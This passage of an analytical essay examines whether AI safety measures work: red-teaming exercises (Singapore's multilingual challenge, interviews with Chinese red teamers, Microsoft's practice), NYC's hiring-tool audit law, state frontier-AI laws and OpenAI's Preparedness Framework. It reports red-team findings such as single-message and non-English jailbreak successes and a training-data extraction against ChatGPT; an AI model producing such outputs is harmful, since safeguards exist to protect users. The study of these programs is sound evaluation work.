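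Two of the headline figures partly reflect how the organizers ran the event. Testers got 86 percent of their successes with a single message, but the organizers deliberately designed the scoring to favor single messages, which are easier to turn into a benchmark. Testers also got 69 percent of their successes in regional languages and the rest in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it notes that the testers' fluency influenced the split. If testers also made 69 percent of their attempts in regional languages, the success rate would have been the same in English as in the regional languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues were surprised by how well refusals learned in English carried over to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch in one family of Microsoft models. Both findings could be right, because a model might well refuse dangerous requests in every language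 and still repeat local stereotypes.

The organizers of the earlier round planned to turn its results into benchmarks so that developers could test later models for the biases it found. In the next round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether applications leak data. That round therefore did not check whether the biases had become rarer.

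### What happens to a finding

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming. Eleven said that testing began only after engineers had built the product, when fixing a flaw in its basic design would be expensive. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day, that they should let the defending team win because it would save trouble later. Another team found that it could interfere with a weather prediction system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and managers angrily ordered the testers to stop. The testers had done their job by finding an unknown failure, but they lacked the time and authority to get it fixed.

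Red teamers often had little authority to insist that their findings be acted on. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An outside standard sometimes gave their findings more weight. One company came under a lot of pressure when testing showed that its virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup did not meet Apple's App Store requirements.

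Regulation could also narrow what testers looked for. Some mainly checked whether a chatbot would repeat words from an official list, which in one case had four to five thousand terms. This check can only find failures that someone has already named. An engineer at an online retailer said that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it would aim to be "the second least" compliant. Fear of punishment may have deterred careless design there, but only enough to keep the company ahead of its worst competitor.

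One interviewee thought that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model looked for faults in predictable places. Outside testers avoid this habit but usually get less access. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 22 interviews with people who design or evaluate red teaming data. It concludes that practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook who uses the system and in what setting.

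Ren and colleagues' study shows several points at which a finding can get lost, none of which would lower the number of failures a program reports. They recruited partly through contacts, and more than half of their interviewees had under a year's experience, so the study can't show how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere.

### Is it security theater?

Feffer and colleagues made a similar complaint after examining public documents on six exercises from 2023 or earlier, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every exercise uncovered harmful behavior, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But none led a developer not to release a model, and readers often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the faults. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that make people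 feel safe without protecting them.

The fact that no release has been canceled is weak evidence for this charge, because a developer would release the model whether it had repaired every fault or none. The lack of repair records is better evidence, although a company may fix faults without saying so.

Feffer and colleagues also point out that a developer's own team may never recommend stopping a release, because its employer wants to launch, while outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it. Publicity may give outsiders some power. When researchers found that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data, they told OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product only after publication. As with the Wisconsin hospitals, the private report may have had less effect than the public one, though this is a single case and the repair may simply have taken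 90 days.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite this criticism among the doubts they want to address. They answer that a good red team imitates real attacks on whole products, and that developers should repeat cycles of testing and repair, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. They accept that nobody can make a system perfectly secure, and aim instead to make an attack cost the attacker more than it is worth. This goal is sensible, and a company could measure progress toward it by recording how much skilled work it takes to find a new fault before and after each cycle. But the paper gives no such figures, and only one of its five case studies describes a repair, in which engineers updated an old video component and isolated it from the network.

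Kennedy and colleagues instead propose opening red teaming to the public in partnership with government bodies. This would bring in more varied testers and make them less dependent on the developer. It would not by itself give anyone the power to require fixes, so it addresses the complaint about who does the testing better than the complaint about what happens after the testing.

### Repair or clearance at Microsoft

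Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the teams that build the products are responsible for the fixes. Two CMO configurations are consistent with what the company has published:

- **Repair.** Where the red team reports well before release and the product team has engineers to spare (C), a working example shows them what is wrong and why it matters (M), and they remove the underlying fault (O).
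- **Clearance.** Where the report arrives just before a fixed release date (C), managers treat the finished review as permission to launch and engineers block only the reported examples (M), so similar attacks still work (O).

In either case, the red team would report many failures and the product team would mark them as resolved, so an evaluator would need other records to tell the two cases apart.

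| Record | Prediction if repair is right | Prediction if clearance is right |
|---|---|---|
| Retests with the reported examples | The attacks no longer work | The attacks no longer work |
| Retests by new testers with fresh attacks on the same faults | Few succeed | Nearly as many succeed as before |
| Engineers' notes on what they changed | Changes to whatever caused the fault | Blocks on particular examples |
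| Release dates | Some move while serious faults remain | None move |
| Incidents after release | Few involve a fault the red team had reported | Many do |

The retests with fresh attacks matter most. If such attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time before the repairs, a fall to 3 percent would support the first configuration, and a fall to 25 percent would support the second. The testers would need similar skill and equal time before and after the repairs.

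Both configurations may be right, for different products. With more than 100 products, an evaluator could check whether repairs lasted longer where the red team had reported earlier. But Microsoft may test its riskiest products first or give them its best engineers, which would bias the comparison. To avoid this, the company could choose at random which of the waiting products the red team tests first, as long as none launches untested. If repairs to the products tested early last no longer than repairs to the others, time before release is not the context that matters, and the evaluator should look next at who has the authority to delay a launch.

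## Governance rules for AI

If a red team has no authority to delay a launch, a rule can give somebody that authority. Governments and companies have adopted rules that call for audits, staff training, ethics boards, published safety plans and reports of accidents. People can follow such rules seriously or only on paper, as hospital staff did with the catheter checklist, and official figures may look the same either way.

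Gagua and colleagues used the realist method to review how public bodies apply principles such as fairness and transparency to their AI systems. In March 2024 they searched a database of publications and found 1,301 records. They kept 89 after reading the abstracts and 21 after reading the full texts. Most of the 21 studies concerned software that supports decisions in areas such as welfare, immigration, education and public safety.

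The reviewers found 75 interventions in these studies. They copied out what each study reported about context, mechanism and outcome, sorted the passages into types, and linked them into chains. The contexts ranged from staff skills and the division of roles to regulation and public trust. Several mechanisms are ways of complying with a rule. In proactive compliance, an organization acts on the rule before anyone forces it to. In reactive compliance, it acts only after a crisis, and in symbolic compliance, it only appears to comply. Other mechanisms include learning, leaving decisions to the AI system, and challenging its actions.

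### Audits, training and ethics boards

Each of these three measures had good results in some places and poor ones in others.

| Measure | Context | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Strong regulation and a capable organization | Proactive compliance | More accountability and fairness, but extra work or responsibility pushed onto outsiders |
| Audits | A fragmented organization | Symbolic compliance | Outsiders see more, but nobody becomes more accountable |
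| Staff training | Staff who know little about AI and change jobs often | Staff learn to interpret the system's outputs | More transparency |
| Staff training | Courses that do not suit what staff can do | Staff rely more on the system | Weaker oversight |
| Ethics boards | Clearly defined roles | Members from several fields question the system | More transparency, accountability and fairness |
| Ethics boards | No power to enforce advice, or a late start | Members question the system but cannot insist | Gaps in accountability |

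The contrast between the two kinds of audit comes from only three studies. Audits supported accountability in Spain and the Netherlands but became symbolic in Finland. The successful cases had both stronger regulation and more capable organizations, so the review cannot establish whether a strict regulator could make audits effective in a fragmented organization.

Impact assessments, in which staff write down a system's likely effects on people, offer a slightly better test because their effects changed over time within projects. In Danish, British and Dutch studies, the assessments improved transparency and privacy while engineers were designing the system. These gains eroded once the system was being deployed, as organizations cared more about the documents than about acting on them. Perhaps staff took the assessment seriously only while changes were easy to make.

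Training helped staff in India, the Netherlands and Finland to interpret an AI system's outputs, but in American, Finnish and British studies it made staff rely on the system more. The reviewers think the second result occurred where nobody had adapted the course to local staff. Based on the experiments on human oversight, another explanation may be that courses explained how the system worked without showing staff when it had been wrong. An agency could test this by adding the system's past mistakes to the course in a randomly chosen half of its offices.

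Finland's AuroraAI program, which developed AI-based public services, had an ethics board where people from different disciplines discussed the system and supported the use of anonymized data. But the organizers set the board up late, which limited its influence. Elsewhere, boards and new oversight roles lacked power, or managers did not share their aims. Chinese red teamers described much the same problems.

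### What the review's counts cannot show

For internal measures such as training and boards, the reviewers counted 12 cases of improved transparency, 9 of improved accountability and 16 of accountability gaps. These counts do not show that the measures fail more often than they work, because one measure can appear in several counts and several studies reported both a gain and a gap. Researchers also choose which cases to write up, and more of them write about scandals than about quiet successes. The counts do not show how large each change was or what would have happened without the measure.

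Nine of the 21 studies come from Scandinavia, which the reviewers evidently take to include Finland. Public bodies in these countries work in similar ways, so these nine studies provide less varied evidence than nine from different parts of the world would.

The source studies rarely named a mechanism, so the reviewers often had to infer one. Sometimes they could not tell whether a passage described a mechanism or a context. They checked one another's work and returned to the sources, but they accept that the coding was partly subjective. They present their causal explanations as plausible rather than definitive.

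Like the six "mechanisms" in the study of London's health services, "symbolic compliance" describes what an organization did but not why. Staff may produce an empty audit because they have no time for a proper one, or because they know nobody will read it. More staff would help in the first case, and a more demanding regulator in the second. An evaluator would have to ask the people who wrote the audit why it was empty, and check whether anyone changed the system after reading it.

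### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it can be to tell even whether people are obeying a rule. The law took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers who use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

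The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose 60 of 200 men pass an automated screen and 45 of 200 women do. The selection rates are 30 and 22.5 percent, and the impact ratio is

22.5 / 30 = 0.75

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply. The law relies on how candidates and employers react to the published ratios. Candidates might avoid employers with biased tools, or employers might buy fairer tools because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, much as hospitals might respond to a public score.

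For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The study did not use realist evaluation, but it sets out the law's theory of change.

This could mean that most employers were breaking the law, or that the law did not apply to them. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover an employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight, even if it covers a competitor that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders cannot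 see how it makes employment decisions.

The count of published audits therefore combines two unknowns:

share of employers that publish = share the law covers × share of those that publish

Both of these lines give the same result:

0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05

0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05

In the first case every employer obeys the law, and in the second nine out of ten covered employers do not. Counting more websites would make the 5 percent figure more precise but would not show which case is true. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning that when investigators find no audit, they cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The formula is also too simple, because some employers publish audits when they don't have to. One posted an audit with a long statement that the law did not apply to its tool.

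### Looking behind the missing audits

Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said New York City's law on AI hiring tools did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers had given up the tools. If the tools were biased, removing them may have helped candidates while leaving fewer audits to publish. It may also have returned decisions to recruiters who were just as biased and whom nobody audits.

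There is also direct evidence of non-compliance from a companion study, in which several auditors said that clients had paid them to audit a tool the law covered and then declined to post the result. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because the fine for a single continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), while a poor impact ratio could help someone win a far more expensive discrimination case. The same rule could therefore lead employers to publish good results and hide bad ones.

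The early audits fit this explanation, since only 9 of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined a larger collection of 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, the chance that a report contained at least one would be

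1 − (377/386)^30 ≈ 0.51

Many employers did publish unfavorable figures, so fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation for the missing audits.

A published audit may also reveal little about the tool. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, but the figure was still 28 percent when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others. At least one audit used randomly generated scores instead of scores from real applicants.

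The law's measure can miss bias even when the data are complete. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15 ≈ 0.33, but an honest employer could publish the ratio of 1 without ever calculating the one for interviews.

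### Enforcement that waits for complaints

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but candidates seldom know enough about an employer's software to complain. Those who tried might not have got through, since 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

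The city checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. This is good evidence that the city's checks were weak. The comparison doesn't help explain the missing audits, because the city chose companies that researchers already knew had published one. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with few complaints and superficial checks, it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been widespread.

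Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these bias audits for employers, say the city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it did.

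The department may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a bigger budget, a new research division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. If inspections increase, they could show which explanation for the missing audits is right. If covered employers had been ignoring the law, many should now publish audits while still using the same tools. If the law never applied to most employers, inspectors will find few violations and the number of audits will stay low. If employers would rather give up a tool than publish an audit, vendors should lose customers in the city. To tell the last two apart, an evaluator needs figures on both who uses the tools and who publishes audits.

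### State laws for the largest developers

Newer state laws cover the few companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for managing severe risks) and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

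Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, beginning in 2028. As of early December 2026, only California's rules apply, and an evaluator can do little more than write down how each rule should work and what would show that it doesn't.

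| Rule | Assumed mechanism | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Managers keep promises that outsiders can check | Developers weaken a promise shortly before a new model would break it |
| Incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Officials learn of a danger early enough to warn others, and staff look harder for incidents | Journalists or researchers uncover serious incidents that the developer knew about and did not report |
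| Yearly independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Managers fix weaknesses because somebody without a stake in the launch will look for them | Auditors approve a developer whose records later show that it ignored its own framework |
| Protection for whistleblowers (California) | Employees report dangers because they no longer fear losing their jobs | Employees knew of a serious breach and still kept quiet for fear of dismissal |

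It is easy to check whether a large developer has published a framework, so these laws partly avoid the problem of null compliance. The problem returns with incident reports, since a year without any could mean that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them. A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. Officials would need another source of information about incidents, such as reports from customers or outside researchers, to see what share the developers had disclosed.

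The fines alone are unlikely to change developers' behavior much. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and less for a larger one. If the law does change how developers behave, it will more likely be because managers fear bad publicity, stricter laws or lawsuits. An evaluator could ask managers which of these came up when they decided how to comply.

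### Three laws and the same few companies

Comparing safety across the three states is a poor way to test their rules, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Illinois will have independent audits, for example, and California has none. If the Illinois audits lead a company to improve its security, Californians will benefit as well. A researcher who compared the two states after 2028 would then find no difference and might conclude that the audits had done nothing.

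Statisticians have a formula for how much information such overlapping cases provide. If there are n observations in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the observations within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose six companies fall under all three laws. That gives 18 pairs of company and state, in groups of three. If a company behaves almost identically in every state, so that ρ is 0.9, the effective number is

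18 / (1 + 2 × 0.9) ≈ 6.4

Three laws therefore provide hardly more evidence than one. Even six is generous, because the companies watch one another and hire one another's staff.

The laws' different starting dates are less useful for comparison than those in the English catheter program, where units that had not yet joined showed what was happening without it. When New York's law takes effect, the same developers will already have spent a year under California's. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours also has little reason to wait 15 days before telling California, so nobody will be able to see which deadline works better.

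Comparisons within companies are more promising. An evaluator could look at decisions before and after each law took effect, and compare risks a framework covers with similar risks it leaves out. If a company became more careful about both kinds of risk at the same time, the cause was probably something other than the framework. Developers just below the revenue threshold might also serve as a comparison, though there are few of them and their models may be less capable.

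### What OpenAI's framework promises

The effect of a law that requires frameworks depends partly on what the frameworks contain. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's April 2025 framework provision by provision. It uses affordance theory rather than realist evaluation. Affordance theory studies what an object makes easy or hard for particular people to do, and the paper uses it to sort provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action.

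Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requests some safety measures but does not require any. The requested measures include evaluating whether OpenAI's models could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that speeds up AI development. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they name, can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The board can reverse that decision, but the framework does not require it to. Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would, given its failed attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

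OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than the analysis's summary suggests, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

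Some of the other criticisms go too far. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework gives priority to only 3 of 24 categories in a standard list of AI risks, but the framework is for severe harms, and the list also includes environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI also tested its o3 and o4-mini models for several risks outside the framework, including bias and deception. The charge that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium-level dangerous capabilities is too strong, and "allows" would be fairer. OpenAI dropped the "medium" label because the label had played no part in its decisions.

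The central finding is sound, because a reader of the framework cannot be sure that OpenAI will carry out any particular measure. But the text alone does not show what managers do. In Dalkin and colleagues' terms, the framework provides resources, such as an advisory group and the power to overrule it, and the analysis does not cover the reasoning of the people who use them. An executive might follow the group's advice every time or ignore it whenever a competitor is ahead. A record of each recommendation, the decision that followed and what competitors had just released would show which is closer to the truth, and auditors in Illinois could ask for one from 2028.

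The wording of frameworks may also change now that states require them. If officials can punish a company for breaking its own framework (C), its lawyers have a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones (M), and violations become rarer without anyone becoming safer (O). Researchers could test this by using Coggins and colleagues' categories to sort the provisions of each developer's frameworks from before and after January 2026, without knowing the documents' dates. If provisions that were demands have become requests, the laws have weakened the promises they were meant to enforce.
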